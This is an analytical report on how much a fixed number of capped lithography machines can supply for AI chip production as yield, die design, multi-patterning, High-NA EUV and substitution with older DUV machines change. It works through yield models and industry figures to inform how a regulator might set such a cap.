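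By the same conversion, the roughly 280 machines installed at the start of 2026 could supply about 80 gigawatts a year if they made only parts for Rubin systems. Patel expected the United States to add roughly 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2026. The comparison is rough, since other countries are building too and most of the chips being installed are older than Rubin. But it suggests that AI uses well below the EUV fleet's full output, so AI computing could grow without new machines.

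EUV machines may not currently limit chip production. Patel said that the main shortage in 2026 and 2027 was cleanroom space, because chip plants take two to three years to build, and that EUV machines would become the bottleneck by 2028 or 2029. If he is right, a cap set slightly below the current number of machines might have little effect on computing output for a year or two, then quite suddenly start to reduce it.

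### Why gigawatts and operations per second disagree

Patel answers in gigawatts, which measure the electric power available to the chips. That unit is convenient for planning power supplies, but a regulator mostly cares about how much computation the chips can do with that power.

Suppose a plant switches from one chip to another of the same size, with the same yield and number of EUV passes. The old chip uses 1,000 watts and does 1,000 trillion operations per second, while the new one uses 2,000 watts and does 3,000 trillion. Each lithography machine now supports twice as many gigawatts but three times as many operations per second. If the new chip used 1,000 watts instead, a regulator counting gigawatts would see no change even though computing output had tripled.

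Real chips have changed by more than this. Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Patel gives 1,000 to 2,000 trillion for the later Blackwell generation and about 5,000 trillion for Rubin. These figures are for whole chips, and a Blackwell chip contains two large dies. Blackwell is therefore about three to six times as fast as the A100 per chip, but only about 1.6 to 3.2 times as fast per die. The conversion formula uses the per-die figure.

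The number of operations a chip can perform also depends on the precision of the numbers it processes. Nvidia designed the A100 around 16-bit numbers but Rubin mostly around 4-bit and 6-bit numbers, which are less precise and take less work to process. A 16-bit comparison therefore understates Rubin's advantage at the work it was built for. Links between chips also affect performance. Patel said that Blackwell can produce about 20 times as much output as Hopper, the previous generation, when running some large AI models at the same response speed, although it performs only two or three times as many raw operations. Both generations use the same manufacturing process, so the improvement did not come from better lithography.

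Estimates of AI chip supply use different units. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) puts world supply at very roughly 10²² operations per second a year, or about 5 million Blackwell chips. By Patel's figure, the same number of Rubin chips would provide 2.5 times as much. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt instead use total operations in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, and find that manufacturing is unlikely to provide more than 10³⁶ by 2034 because skilled workers will be scarce. Converting a number of chips into total operations also requires knowing how long the chips run and how busy they are, neither of which an inspector could learn at a chip plant.

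### Which factors can keep growing

Availability, utilisation, die yield and the AI share of wafers are percentages, so none can exceed 100%. Throughput and performance per die also have physical limits, but no comparable ceiling that a regulator could write into a cap. The table shows how much each factor could still add from a plausible starting point. The 90% availability figure is Patel's. The 80% utilisation figure is the long-run average for whole plants in *Lithography Intensity And Long-Term Wafer Demand* (Patel and Ahmad, 2022), so it is only a rough guide to a single type of machine. The yield is the hypothetical plant's in year 4, and the AI share is an assumption.

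| Factor | Starting point | Ceiling | Most it can still add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | 90% | 100% | 11% |
| Utilisation | 80% | 100% | 25% |
| Die yield | 80% | 100% | 25% |
| AI share of wafers | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Throughput | 75 wafers per hour (effective) | None near | No fixed limit |
| Performance per die | Depends on the chip | None near | No fixed limit |

The table leaves out passes per wafer and dies per wafer. Each layer that needs the capped machine takes at least one pass. A designer can fit more dies on a wafer mainly by making each die smaller and less powerful.

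If all four percentages reached 100%, which no real plant could manage, output per machine would rise by a factor of about 3.5, and they could add nothing further. A cautious regulator could allow for this from the start by setting the cap as if all four were already at 100%. If throughput grew by 10% a year and performance per die by 20%, output per machine would rise by the same factor in about four and a half years and could keep rising.

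## How much can better yield add?

Yield cannot exceed 100%, so the potential gain depends on the starting yield. A plant making phone chips may already get working chips from most of each wafer and have little left to gain. A plant making very large AI dies on a new process may start at 20% and could more than triple its output of good dies without installing more machines.

### Lost wafers and lost dies

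Line yield is the share of wafers that survive processing, and die yield is the share of chips on those wafers that work. *Yield Modeling and Analysis* (Leachman, 2014), lecture notes from the University of California, Berkeley, attributes wafer losses to physical damage and to mistakes such as skipping a step or running the wrong recipe. The conversion formula counts only finished wafers, so a wafer scrapped near the end of the line adds nothing to output even though it has used most of its exposure passes. But a plant that eliminated a 5% wafer loss would raise its output by only about 5%.

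Die yield usually has more room to improve. Many dies fail because of tiny random defects, such as a particle that shorts two wires or a pinhole in an insulating film. Others fail in a pattern, which Leachman calls systematic losses. If a film comes out too thick near the edge of every wafer, it can ruin all the dies there. In his figures for eleven products from five chipmakers surveyed in 2002 and 2003, systematic losses were a larger problem than random defects for eight of the products.

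Packaging can waste good dies too. *Chiplet Actuary* (2022), a cost model for processors, calculates an ordinary chip's overall yield by multiplying the yields of wafer processing, die production, packaging and final testing.

### Two formulas for die yield

The simplest model assumes that defects land on the wafer at random, independently of each other, and that a single one kills a die. A die with an area of A square centimetres, on a wafer with D defects per square centimetre, then has A × D defects on average. The Poisson distribution gives the chance that it has none:

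Yield = exp(−A × D)

Doubling a die's area squares its yield, so if a 1 cm² die yields 80%, a 2 cm² die made on the same line yields 64%. Defects from different steps add up, so engineers can calculate how much fixing one step would raise output. Removing 0.02 defects per cm² would raise the output of good dies by 2% for 1 cm² dies and by 14% for 6.65 cm² dies.

A 6.65 cm² die is a reasonable size for an AI processor. It takes up a little over three-quarters of the largest area an EUV machine can expose at once. The table compares it with a 1 cm² phone chip as the same plant gets cleaner.

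| Defects per cm² | Yield of a 6.65 cm² AI die | Yield of a 1 cm² phone chip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 20% | 79% |
| 0.14 | 39% | 87% |
| 0.05 | 72% | 95% |
| Gain from 0.24 to 0.05 | 3.5 times | 1.2 times |
| Most it could still gain | 1.4 times | 1.05 times |

The same machines end up making 3.5 times as many good AI dies. After that, making the plant perfectly clean could raise output by only another factor of 1.4. If the plant made phone chips instead, the whole clean-up would raise its output by about a fifth, which a regulator might reasonably ignore.

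The Poisson model is too pessimistic about large dies, however, because real defects cluster. *Exploiting defect clustering for yield and reliability prediction* confirmed this with data from 77,000 IBM microprocessors. Extra defects on an already ruined die do no further harm, so clustered defects ruin fewer dies than the same number spread out. In an example from UMBC's course *Design Verification & Testing*, a wafer of 22 chips has 12 good ones when the defects are spread out and 17 when they cluster.

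Yield can be much higher when defects are clustered. Suppose a wafer averages 0.24 defects per cm² and each die is 6.65 cm². If the defects are spread randomly over the whole wafer, about 20% of the dies work. If they are all on one half, about 4% of the dies on that half work and all of the dies on the other half do, so the yield is 52%.

The negative binomial model handles this by letting the defect density vary from place to place, following what statisticians call a gamma distribution, and averaging the Poisson yield over all the values it takes:

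Yield = (1 + A × D ÷ α)^(−α)

The cluster parameter, α, is lower when defects bunch together more. As α becomes very large, the formula turns back into the Poisson model. The US chip industry adopted the negative binomial in its 1997 roadmap, according to Semiconductor Digest, and researchers still use it, for instance in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors* (2026). For the 6.65 cm² die, it gives these yields:

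| Defects per cm² | Poisson | Mild clustering (α = 5) | Strong clustering (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 20% | 25% | 31% |
| 0.14 | 39% | 43% | 47% |
| 0.05 | 72% | 72% | 74% |
| Gain from 0.24 to 0.05 | 3.5 times | 2.9 times | 2.4 times |

*Multilevel Clustering Fault Model for IC Manufacture* treats defect clustering as negligible once α exceeds 4 or 5, but clustering at that level still makes a visible difference for a die this large on a process with many defects. Clustering raises low yields much more than high ones, so it reduces the gain from removing defects. The factor of 3.5 is therefore nearer the top of the plausible range than the middle.

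It also means that a regulator cannot work out the yield from the defect density alone. Conversely, Leachman notes that someone who knows only a die's yield and area cannot tell which α to use, and so cannot calculate the defect density. A regulator who can choose which figure to request should ask for the yield of the actual product.

### How quickly defects fall

TSMC has published the most useful recent figures, although it does so to attract customers. *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’* (Cutress, 2020) reports that TSMC's 7 nm process, N7, reached 0.09 defects per cm² three quarters after high-volume production began. The next process, N5, was at 0.10 to 0.11 in August 2020, the year it entered mass production, and TSMC expected it to drop below 0.10 the next quarter. Cutress suggests that EUV helped, because one EUV step can replace four older ones and each step is another chance to ruin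 a die.

Yield does not keep improving at its early pace. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Talks 7nm, 5nm, Yield, And Next-Gen 5G And HPC Packaging* reports that N7's defect density fell faster than that of any earlier TSMC process, but then levelled off close to where its predecessors had. TSMC had also begun to report defect densities separately for high-performance chips of 2.5 cm² and larger, so the figure quoted for a process may not apply to an AI die.

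TSMC's newest process in mass production is N2. In April 2025, two quarters before mass production, N2 had a lower defect density than N3, N5 and N7 had at the same stage, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density*. A year later, TSMC said N2's yield was still improving faster than N3's had, according to TechNode (2026).

Intel had a harder time with 18A, its competing process. In October 2025 its finance chief, David Zinsner, said that yields were good enough to supply customers but not to earn the margins Intel wanted, and that he expected industry-standard yields only in 2027, Tom's Hardware reported. Intel may have reached them sooner. In July 2026 TechSpot cited a BlueFin Research Partners note suggesting that 18A had probably reached the lower end of the 0.1 to 0.2 defects per cm² typical of mature processes.

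| Process | Defects per cm² | Implied yield of a 6.65 cm² die (Poisson) |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC N7, three quarters into volume production | 0.09 | 55% |
| TSMC N5, August 2020 | 0.10 to 0.11 | 48% to 51% |
| Intel 18A, July 2026 (analyst estimate) | about 0.1 | about 51% |
| Intel 14A, June 2026 (in development) | 0.5 | 4% |

The last row comes from Digital Citizen's *Intel 14A Defect Density Progress Could Point to an Earlier 2028 Launch*, a second-hand report, so the exact number is somewhat uncertain. None of these processes had reached 0.05. On the Poisson model, a plant that went from 0.24 to N7's 0.09 would make 2.7 times as many good large dies, compared with 3.5 times if it reached 0.05.

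Analysts also quote yields directly. LaPedus, in *Intel Posts Results, Losses Mount For Foundry Unit*, cites estimates from the investment bank KeyBanc that Intel's 18A yield rose from 65% to 85% in one quarter of 2026, compared with 90% for TSMC's N2 and 50–60% for Samsung's SF2. These percentages mean little without a die size. If they referred to 1 cm² dies, the corresponding Poisson yields for a 6.65 cm² die would be 6% and 34% for Intel before and after, and 50% for TSMC. Intel's improvement would then have added 31% to its output of small dies while multiplying its output of large ones by six. (With strong clustering, it would be a little under three.)

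The same caution applies to test chips. AnandTech's *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020* points out that a small test chip yielded 80% on average before N5 entered volume production, but that the yield was much lower when scaled to the size of a phone processor.

Yield is also hard to separate from a plant's other improvements. Tan and Zinsner (2026) report in *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* that Intel's output of 18A rose by more than 50% in the second quarter of 2026. They credit the strong quarter at Intel's factories to better yields, shorter cycle times and more wafer starts, but don't say how much each contributed. An inspector who knew only Intel's output could not tell how much of the growth came from new machines.

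Older data from several companies gives a better idea of how yield normally improves. For the survey of five chipmakers, Leachman and a colleague, C. Neil Berglund, calculated the yield loss for a standard 0.5 cm² die. On average, it shrank by 4.4% a month on the 350 nm process, 4.0% on 250 nm and 6.5% on 180 nm. Each month's percentage applies to the remaining loss, so at 4% a month, a plant losing half its dies would be losing 48% a month later. At these rates, the loss would fall by between 39% and 55% over a year.

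Products varied widely around these averages. At 180 nm, the slowest improved by 2.1% a month and the fastest by 12%. At the average rates, a plant would need about two to three years to cut defect density from 0.24 to 0.05. The data are more than twenty years old, but TSMC's experience with N7 and N5 doesn't suggest that learning has slowed since.

A cap might slow this learning. TSMC says that high volume and a wide variety of products help it find and fix defects sooner, and its *Celebrating One Billion 7nm Chips* (2020) makes a similar point about practice. A country with few machines processes fewer wafers and so gets fewer chances to learn. But a chipmaker that cannot add machines has more reason to spend on yield. Even without a cap, all but one of the companies in Leachman's survey ran every critical layer of a wafer through the same lithography machine. This made production less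 efficient but improved yield enough to be worthwhile.

### Selling imperfect dies and making smaller ones

A chipmaker can get more sellable dies from a wafer without removing any defects. Large processors contain many copies of the same calculating unit, so the manufacturer can switch off a defective unit and sell the die with the others working. Intel did something similar during the shortage of early 2026, when it turned dies it would have scrapped into cheaper products, according to TweakTown's *Intel is now trying to keep up with AI demand*. The standard for a good die therefore depends partly on demand.

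Cerebras makes AI processors the size of a wafer, and it has to design them to work despite defects because it can't throw away the bad parts. *Wafer-scale Computing* (2023) estimates that at 0.09 defects per cm², about 40% of the 5.1 cm² sections of Cerebras's WSE-2 chip would contain at least one defect.

Suppose the 6.65 cm² die has 20 identical units covering 80% of its area, and a defect in the other 20% still kills it. The maker sells every die with at least 18 working units as an 18-unit chip. At 0.24 defects per cm², the share of sellable dies rises from 20% to 64%. Each does 90% as much work as a full die, so the wafer supplies 57% of the computing of a flawless wafer of full dies. That is 2.8 times as much as the maker would get by selling only perfect dies.

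Designers can also split a large processor into several smaller dies, called chiplets, and join them in the package. If the 6.65 cm² die becomes four dies of about 1.66 cm², each yields 67% at 0.24 defects per cm². The benefit depends on testing the dies before assembly, because four untested dies would all work only 20% of the time, the same as the large die.

Chiplets need extra area for the links between them, and assembly sometimes fails. If the links add 10% to the area and 98% of packages work (KeyBanc's estimate for Intel's EMIB-T packaging), the wafer supplies 57% of what a flawless wafer of single large dies would. Poor bonding could eliminate most of the gain from splitting dies into chiplets. *Wafer-scale Computing* describes research in which more than 99.99% of connections worked, but with over 2,000 connections per chiplet, only 81% of chiplets bonded successfully. If each processor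 needed four such chiplets to bond, only 44% of processors would work.

The table shows each method's computing per wafer as a share of what a defect-free wafer of large dies would supply. All the figures use the Poisson model.

| Defects per cm² | Perfect large dies only | Two of 20 units switched off | Four chiplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 20% | 57% | 57% |
| 0.14 | 39% | 72% | 69% |
| 0.05 | 72% | 84% | 81% |
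| Gain from 0.24 to 0.05 | 3.5 times | 1.5 times | 1.4 times |

Both methods recover silicon that defects would otherwise waste, so reducing defects later adds less. Total output can rise to just under five times its starting level, because the plant started at 20% yield and cannot use more than the whole wafer. A regulator who multiplied the 2.8-fold gain from switching off units by the 3.5-fold gain from fewer defects would wrongly expect a nearly tenfold increase. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) combines the two methods by modelling chiplets with spare cores, and the same limit applies.

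These changes can also happen much faster than a reduction in defects. If a maker that had sold only perfect dies started selling those with two units turned off, its computing output could nearly triple as soon as the new product went on sale, with no change in the plant's defect records.

### Can yield alone make a cap obsolete?

Better yield can add a lot to output per machine if the regulator sets the cap early in a process's life and the plant makes large dies that must be free of defects. The table shows how much output per machine would grow between the setting of the cap and the point when defects fall to 0.05 per cm², for different starting defect densities.

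| Defects per cm² when the cap is set | Perfect dies, Poisson | Perfect dies, strong clustering | Two units switched off, Poisson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 3.5 times | 2.4 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.10 | 1.4 times | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |

In the worst case, better yield multiplies output by 3.5 over two to three years. That is roughly 50% to 90% a year, far more than the 26% a year at the hypothetical ten-machine plant, and a cap based on the first year's output would soon be badly wrong. But if the regulator waited until the process had matured, or if the chipmaker was already selling imperfect dies, better yield would add about 10% to 50%, which a regulator could cover with a safety margin.

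The mature phase can last for years. TSMC's N4 process is a modest revision of N5, and *TSMC Manufacturing Update* (Frumusanu, 2021) reports that N4's yields began roughly where N5's already were. N4 entered its fourth year of volume production in 2025, according to TSMC's annual report. A chipmaker can keep designing new processors for such a process without repeating the early work of raising yields, but it has little yield left to gain.

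An entirely new process resets the yield. If a plant moved from a process with 0.05 defects per cm² to one with 0.24, its output of good 6.65 cm² dies would fall by 72% and climb back over the next few years. Yield therefore rises and falls with each generation and contributes much less to growth over a decade than it does in any one process's first two years. Yield also hasn't changed in a consistent direction from one generation to the next. In the older surveys that Leachman analysed, each generation from 500 nm to 180 nm both started and finished with lower yields than the one before. More recently, TSMC's N5 reached better yields than the 7 nm family ever had.

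Chipmakers reduce the effect of the reset by doing much of the learning before they sell any chips made on the new process. Intel reportedly aimed to bring 14A from 0.5 defects per cm² to between 0.1 and 0.2 by early 2027, at least nine months before the planned start of volume production in 2028. Zinsner, Intel's CFO, said that defects on 14A were falling faster than on any Intel process since 22 nm, but TrendForce's *Intel CFO Says 14A Defect Reduction Fastest Since 22nm* (2026) cautions that the process introduces three difficult technologies at once. TSMC's A14, also due in 2028, was yielding close to 90% on a test memory chip in July 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update*. Such chips are highly repetitive, so a commercial processor would not necessarily yield as well.

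Chipmakers can also use a new process for small chips first. N5's first products were phone processors, which are small enough to yield tolerably even when defects are fairly common. By the time the process is used for large AI dies, the chipmaker may already have removed many of the defects while making phone chips. A chipmaker such as China's SMIC may have less freedom to wait if it needs AI dies from its most advanced process straight away, and its yield would then have more room to improve under a cap.

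The number of machines a regulator permits therefore depends heavily on when it measures a plant's output. Suppose one regulator uses the last year of an old process as its baseline, at 0.05 defects per cm², and another uses the first year of the replacement process, at 0.24. To allow the same number of good AI dies, the second regulator would permit about 3.5 times as many machines, assuming both processes need the same number of exposure passes.

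## How does multi-patterning change the wafers each machine can finish?

A plant that halved the number of exposure passes per wafer could finish twice as many wafers on the same machines. The number of passes depends on how the plant prints its finest layers. A fine layer may take one to four passes on the capped machines, and engineers can sometimes change the printing method without changing the chip.

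### Why some layers need several exposures

A machine's light and optics limit how small a feature it can print in one exposure:

Smallest feature = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The factor k1 covers the rest of the process, such as the resist and the angle of the light. Engineers work to lower k1, but it has a physical minimum of 0.25, as SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions* explains. Chipmakers usually quote the pitch, which is the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next. If lines and gaps are equally wide, the pitch is twice the feature size.

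An immersion DUV machine has a wavelength of 193 nm and a numerical aperture of 1.35, so its smallest possible feature is about 36 nm and its smallest pitch about 71 nm. In practice, the industry reached a pitch of about 80 nm with one exposure, according to the chip-design software company Cadence. A standard EUV machine has a wavelength of 13.5 nm and a numerical aperture of 0.33, so its theoretical smallest pitch is about 20 nm. *EUV Requirements Halved?* (Patel, Cozma and Ahmad, 2023) puts the practical limit for lines at about 32 nm.

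The tightest wires on TSMC's 7 nm process have a pitch of 40 nm, which a single EUV exposure can print but is far too fine for a single immersion exposure. On the 5 nm process the pitch is 28 nm. That is too fine even for a single EUV exposure, so EUV plants now use multi-patterning too.

### Exposing again, or multiplying one exposure

The simplest kind of multi-patterning exposes the layer more than once. Suppose a layer needs lines at a 40 nm pitch and the machine can print only 80 nm. The plant divides the pattern between two reticles, each carrying every other line. It prints the first set and etches it into a hard film on the wafer. Then it coats the wafer with fresh resist, prints the second set in the gaps and etches again. The film now holds all the lines, and a final etch copies them into the layer below. Engineers call this litho-etch-litho-etch. It takes two exposure passes, and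 finer patterns can take three or four.

Self-aligned double patterning gets two lines from each line the machine prints. The plant prints temporary lines and deposits a thin film over them, which coats their sides as well as their tops. It etches straight down, removing the film everywhere except on the sides, and then dissolves the temporary lines. Two thin walls remain where each line stood, so the pitch has halved after one exposure. Self-aligned quadruple patterning repeats the deposition and etching with those walls as the temporary lines, which quarters the original pitch.

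*Self-aligned quadruple patterning to meet requirements for fins with high density* describes a process that began with an immersion pattern at a 90 nm pitch, which is easy to print. Two rounds of deposition and etching would reduce the pitch to 22.5 nm, finer than one standard EUV exposure can print. Semiconductor Digest counts one immersion exposure, two depositions and six etches in a similar sequence.

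The method makes only long parallel lines, so the plant still needs extra exposures to cut them into separate wires. The method is also less useful for irregular patterns. A real layer made this way might therefore take two or three exposures instead of one.

Repeated exposure therefore uses up hours on the capped machines, while self-aligned patterning shifts much of the work to machines outside the cap.

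Suppose the hypothetical plant's ten capped machines are immersion machines that made 10 million passes in year 1, enough for 200,000 wafers at 50 passes each, and that six layers took four exposures each, or 24 of the 50 passes. If the plant switches those layers to quadruple patterning, with one exposure for the lines and one for the cuts, they take only 12 passes. Each wafer then needs 38 passes, so the same ten machines can finish 263,000 wafers a year, 32% more. The plant has to buy more deposition and etching equipment to make the switch.

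### EUV passes from one process to the next

TSMC publishes few details of its processes, so most counts of EUV passes come from analysts. Van Gerven's *EUV needs a couple more years to fully mature* gives up to four EUV layers for N7+, TSMC's first process to use EUV, and up to 14 for N5. SemiWiki's summary of a 2022 ASML presentation gives "10+" for a typical 5 nm process. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead* (2023) estimates 25 for N3B, the first version of TSMC's 3 nm process, and 19 for N3E, the revised version. Patel and Ahmad's *TSMC's 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?* (2022) gives the same two numbers.

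The figure of 19 passes is partly a guess. TSMC said that single EUV exposures had replaced double patterning on three critical layers. Taken literally, that removes three passes and leaves 22. WikiChip Fuse took each "layer" to include both the wires and the holes that connect them, so it subtracted six. Dylan Patel's later figure of about 20 for a 3 nm wafer fits WikiChip Fuse's reading better, though he also co-wrote the earlier estimate.

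Evidence for N2 is thinner. A blog post, Live in the Future's *ASML Just Announced 30% More EUV Capacity* (2026), projects 20 to 22 EUV layers, and Wccftech's *TSMC’s 2nm Process Is Expected to Witness Massive Demand, Higher Than 3nm* reports a similar number to 3 nm. The table uses 21 layers for N2 and shows how many wafers ten EUV machines could finish on each process, assuming 600,000 passes per machine per year, which is close to Patel's estimate.

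| TSMC process | EUV passes per wafer | Wafers per year from ten machines | Change from previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| N7+ | 4 | 1,500,000 | |
| N5 | 14 | 429,000 | −71% |
| N3B | 25 | 240,000 | −44% |
| N3E | 19 | 316,000 | +32% |
| N2 | about 21 | 286,000 | −10% |

Wafer output per machine therefore falls with most new generations, although the first drop is a little misleading because N7+ still relied on immersion machines for most of its fine layers. Output can also rise sharply, as it did between N3B, which entered production in late 2022, and N3E, which followed about a year later. If a regulator had set a cap using N3B, the same machines would have finished nearly a third more wafers once the plant switched to N3E.

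Smaller revisions can also save passes. Patel and Ahmad note that N4, a revision of N5, uses fewer masks (reticles), though they don't say how many of the eliminated masks were for EUV.

Fewer wafers can still provide as much computing, because a newer process fits more transistors on each one. Patel and Ahmad estimate that a typical chip is 1.3 times as dense on N3E as on N5. However, an N3E wafer needs about 1.36 times as many EUV passes. By these estimates, a company with a capped EUV fleet would make about 4% fewer transistors a year after moving from N5 to N3E, although the new ones would use less power.

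Pass counts also differ between companies. TrendForce's *Samsung’s 2nm Node Will Reportedly Feature 30% More EUV Layers* (2024) puts Samsung's 3 nm process at 20 EUV layers, its 2 nm process in the high twenties and its 1.4 nm process above 30. At 28 passes per wafer, Samsung would finish a quarter fewer 2 nm wafers than TSMC on the same number of equally fast machines.

*ASML Investor Day takeaways* (Van Gerven, 2024) reports that ASML also expected EUV passes per DRAM wafer to rise, from five in 2025 to between seven and ten in 2030, or fewer if memory makers adopt newer EUV machines. Patel's gigawatt of Rubin chips needs 170,000 DRAM wafers. At seven to ten passes per DRAM wafer, the gigawatt would need 2.4 to 2.9 million EUV passes in total instead of about 2 million, and so four to five machines instead of three and a half. These estimates are probably too high, because finer DRAM also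 stores more per wafer, so the gigawatt would need fewer wafers.

### Three ways to cut passes

Plants can cut immersion passes by using EUV for the finest layers. AnandTech's *TSMC*, a 2020 article on the company's EUV fleet, reports that one EUV layer typically replaces three or four layers made on older machines. As a result, total passes have not risen steadily as chips got finer. The American Enterprise Institute counted more than 80 lithography steps for a 7 nm chip, while Patel gives about 70 for a 3 nm wafer, only 50 of them on older machines. If both counts are right, each older machine can finish about 1.6 times as many 3 nm wafers as 7 nm wafers made without EUV.

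Anyone who could buy EUV machines could therefore easily finish more wafers under a cap on immersion machines alone. If the hypothetical plant moved five of its four-exposure layers to EUV instead of adopting quadruple patterning, each wafer would need 30 immersion passes instead of 50. The ten immersion machines could then finish 333,000 wafers a year, 67% more than before. The plant would need about three EUV machines to keep up.

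High-numerical-aperture EUV (High-NA) reduces the need for multi-patterning with standard EUV, roughly as standard EUV did with immersion. It raises the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55, which makes the smallest printable feature 40% smaller at the same k1. *High-NA is Here (for R&D), EUV Cost, Pattern Shaping Gaining Share* (Patel and Koch, 2025) describes an Intel test in which one High-NA exposure replaced three standard EUV exposures and more than 40 process steps.

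High-NA machines process about 175 wafers an hour, according to More Than Moore's *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon* (2026), which makes them slower than ASML's standard NXE:3800E, rated by ASML at 220. At those speeds, one High-NA pass takes 21 seconds of machine time per wafer, less than the 33 seconds for two standard passes or 49 for three that it can replace.

Without a cap, that second swap would not be worth the cost. IBM's data, which Patel and Koch report, suggest that a High-NA exposure costs about 2.5 times as much as a standard one, so it saves money only when it replaces three or more standard exposures. But a company that can't add machines would be short of machine time, and might pay more per exposure to save some. If the cap counted every EUV machine equally and allowed replacements, it would give owners a reason to adopt High-NA sooner.

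High-NA machines are less convenient for AI chips than for smaller ones. They print at most 26 by 16.5 mm per exposure, half the area of a standard EUV machine. A 6.65 cm² AI die doesn't fit, so the plant has to print it in two halves and join them precisely. Intel wants masks twice as large, which would remove the join and raise the machines' productivity by 23–50%, but ASML has suggested the larger masks might not arrive until early in the next decade.

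Intel already uses High-NA on selected layers of some laptop processors, and ASML (2026) puts the total number of High-NA wafers at more than one million, including tests and research. TSMC has chosen not to use High-NA for its 2 nm process or the next one, A16. ASML expects advanced logic chips to have four to six High-NA layers on average by 2030, according to Silicon Matter's *ASML debunks peak litho narrative*. If a wafer would otherwise need 30 standard EUV passes and High-NA replaced 15 of them with five, EUV machine time per wafer would fall by 29% at the rated speeds. A fleet with the right mix of the two machine types could then finish about 40% more wafers.

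A regulator who knows which process a plant runs may still not know how many passes it uses. Intel has developed two versions of its 14A process, one with High-NA EUV and one without, and Tom's Hardware's *Intel hedges its bet for High-NA EUV with the 14A process node* reports that their yield and design rules are identical. Two plants could therefore make the same chip with different numbers of passes.

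The third way to save passes is to stretch patterns after printing them, using a machine that does no lithography. Applied Materials (2023) sells one called Sculpta. The plant first prints holes or lines far enough apart for the EUV machine to handle in one exposure. Sculpta then fires a ribbon of plasma at the wafer at an angle, which lengthens each shape in one direction and narrows the gap to its neighbour. Without Sculpta, the plant would need a second exposure to get the ends that close.

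Applied Materials has an interest in promoting its pattern-shaping machine, Sculpta. Patel, Cozma and Ahmad point out that shaping can enlarge features and bring their ends closer together, but cannot put more of them in the same area. Still, they expected 2 nm processes to contain more than ten EUV multi-patterning steps without shaping, so there are many steps it might replace. If shaping removed five passes from a wafer that needed 21, a fixed EUV fleet could finish 31% more wafers. By early 2024 chipmakers were running Sculpta in production, and Intel was introducing it on its newest processes, according to Printed Electronics Now's *Applied Materials Expands Patterning Solutions Portfolio for Angstrom Era* (2024).

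### Alignment errors and lost dies

Multi-patterning also ruins some dies. With repeated exposure, the second set of lines has to land midway between the lines of the first. If the gaps should be 20 nm wide but the second exposure lands 3 nm to one side, the gaps alternate between 17 and 23 nm. A larger error can join wires that should be separate, or make a wire miss the connection below it. ASML's NXE:3600D aligns layers printed on different machines of that model to within 1.1 nm, according to SemiWiki, but older machines are much less accurate.

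Self-aligned patterning avoids that error because the temporary lines fix the position of the walls. But it has a similar problem called pitch walking, in which the gaps come out uneven across the whole pattern if the temporary lines are slightly too wide or the film is slightly too thick. For pitches of 18 to 24 nm, Semiconductor Digest gives a specification in which 7 nm lines may vary by only 0.5 nm.

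Extra steps also add random defects. TSMC's N6 process is a version of its 7 nm process with fewer masks, and the company says in *Optimized for Mobile and AI* that having fewer masks gives the same die a better yield on N6.

Cutting passes therefore raises the output of good dies by more than the increase in wafers alone. The hypothetical plant that moved five layers to EUV dropped 20 immersion exposures and added five EUV ones, for a net saving of 15 rounds of exposure and etching. If each round had added 0.002 defects per cm² (a modest assumption), the defect density would fall by 0.03 per cm². Under the Poisson model, the yield of a 6.65 cm² die would then rise by 22%. With 67% more wafers as well, the plant would make about twice as many good AI dies on the same ten immersion machines.

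By the same arithmetic, a company that has to replace EUV with immersion multi-patterning finishes fewer wafers per machine and loses more of the dies on each wafer.

### The class below the cap

That penalty may not be large enough to keep a cap effective. A plant that can't add machines of one class can often use more machines of the class below, and quadruple patterning lets each class make much finer lines than it can print directly. SemiAnalysis calculated how fine for three types of DUV machine. To make lines at a 28 nm pitch, for example, the machine only has to print temporary lines at four times that pitch, or 112 nm. The feature size is half that, 56 nm, which an immersion machine can print with a k1 of 0.39, comfortably above the floor of 0.25.

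| Machine | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Wire pitch it could reach | k1 needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 28 nm, as on TSMC's 5 nm process | 0.39 |
| Dry DUV (no water layer) | 193 nm | 0.93 | 40 nm, as on TSMC's 7 nm process | 0.39 |
| Older dry DUV | 248 nm | 0.93 | 64 nm, as on TSMC's 16 nm process | 0.48 |

These figures show only that the machines could print the lines. The plant would still have to align the cuts and all the other layers, and alignment accuracy varies widely among machines within a class. SemiAnalysis notes that the first 248 nm machine, which Nikon released in 1988, eventually achieved an alignment accuracy of 100 nm, compared with 1.5 nm for a recent immersion machine. A regulator capping the older classes could reasonably exempt the least accurate machines.

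For AI chips, the most important substitution is immersion lithography for EUV, and China's SMIC has already made 7 nm chips with immersion machines. AnandTech gives a top speed of 275 wafers an hour for these machines. If a plant needs three or four immersion exposures to replace one EUV exposure, each machine can complete 69 to 92 such layers an hour. An EUV machine rated at 160 to 220 wafers an hour therefore does the work of roughly two or three immersion machines on those layers. If a cap removed ten EUV machines, the owner could need 20 or 30 more immersion machines to replace them, which would be expensive but possible for a government.

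The extra cost per wafer may be tolerable too. SemiAnalysis estimates that doubling the cost of lithography on a 14 nm process would raise wafer cost by only about 19%. The increase would be larger on finer processes, where lithography makes up more of the total cost.

Patel is more doubtful that the world would fall back on older processes if EUV machines ran short. He thinks it could happen if demand for computing were high enough, but the resulting chips would be worse than their raw speed suggests. Large AI models run across many chips, and if each chip does less, the system spends more time moving data between them. That seems right, but it applies mainly to companies that can choose newer chips. A country under an EUV cap would be choosing between using older chips and having fewer chips.

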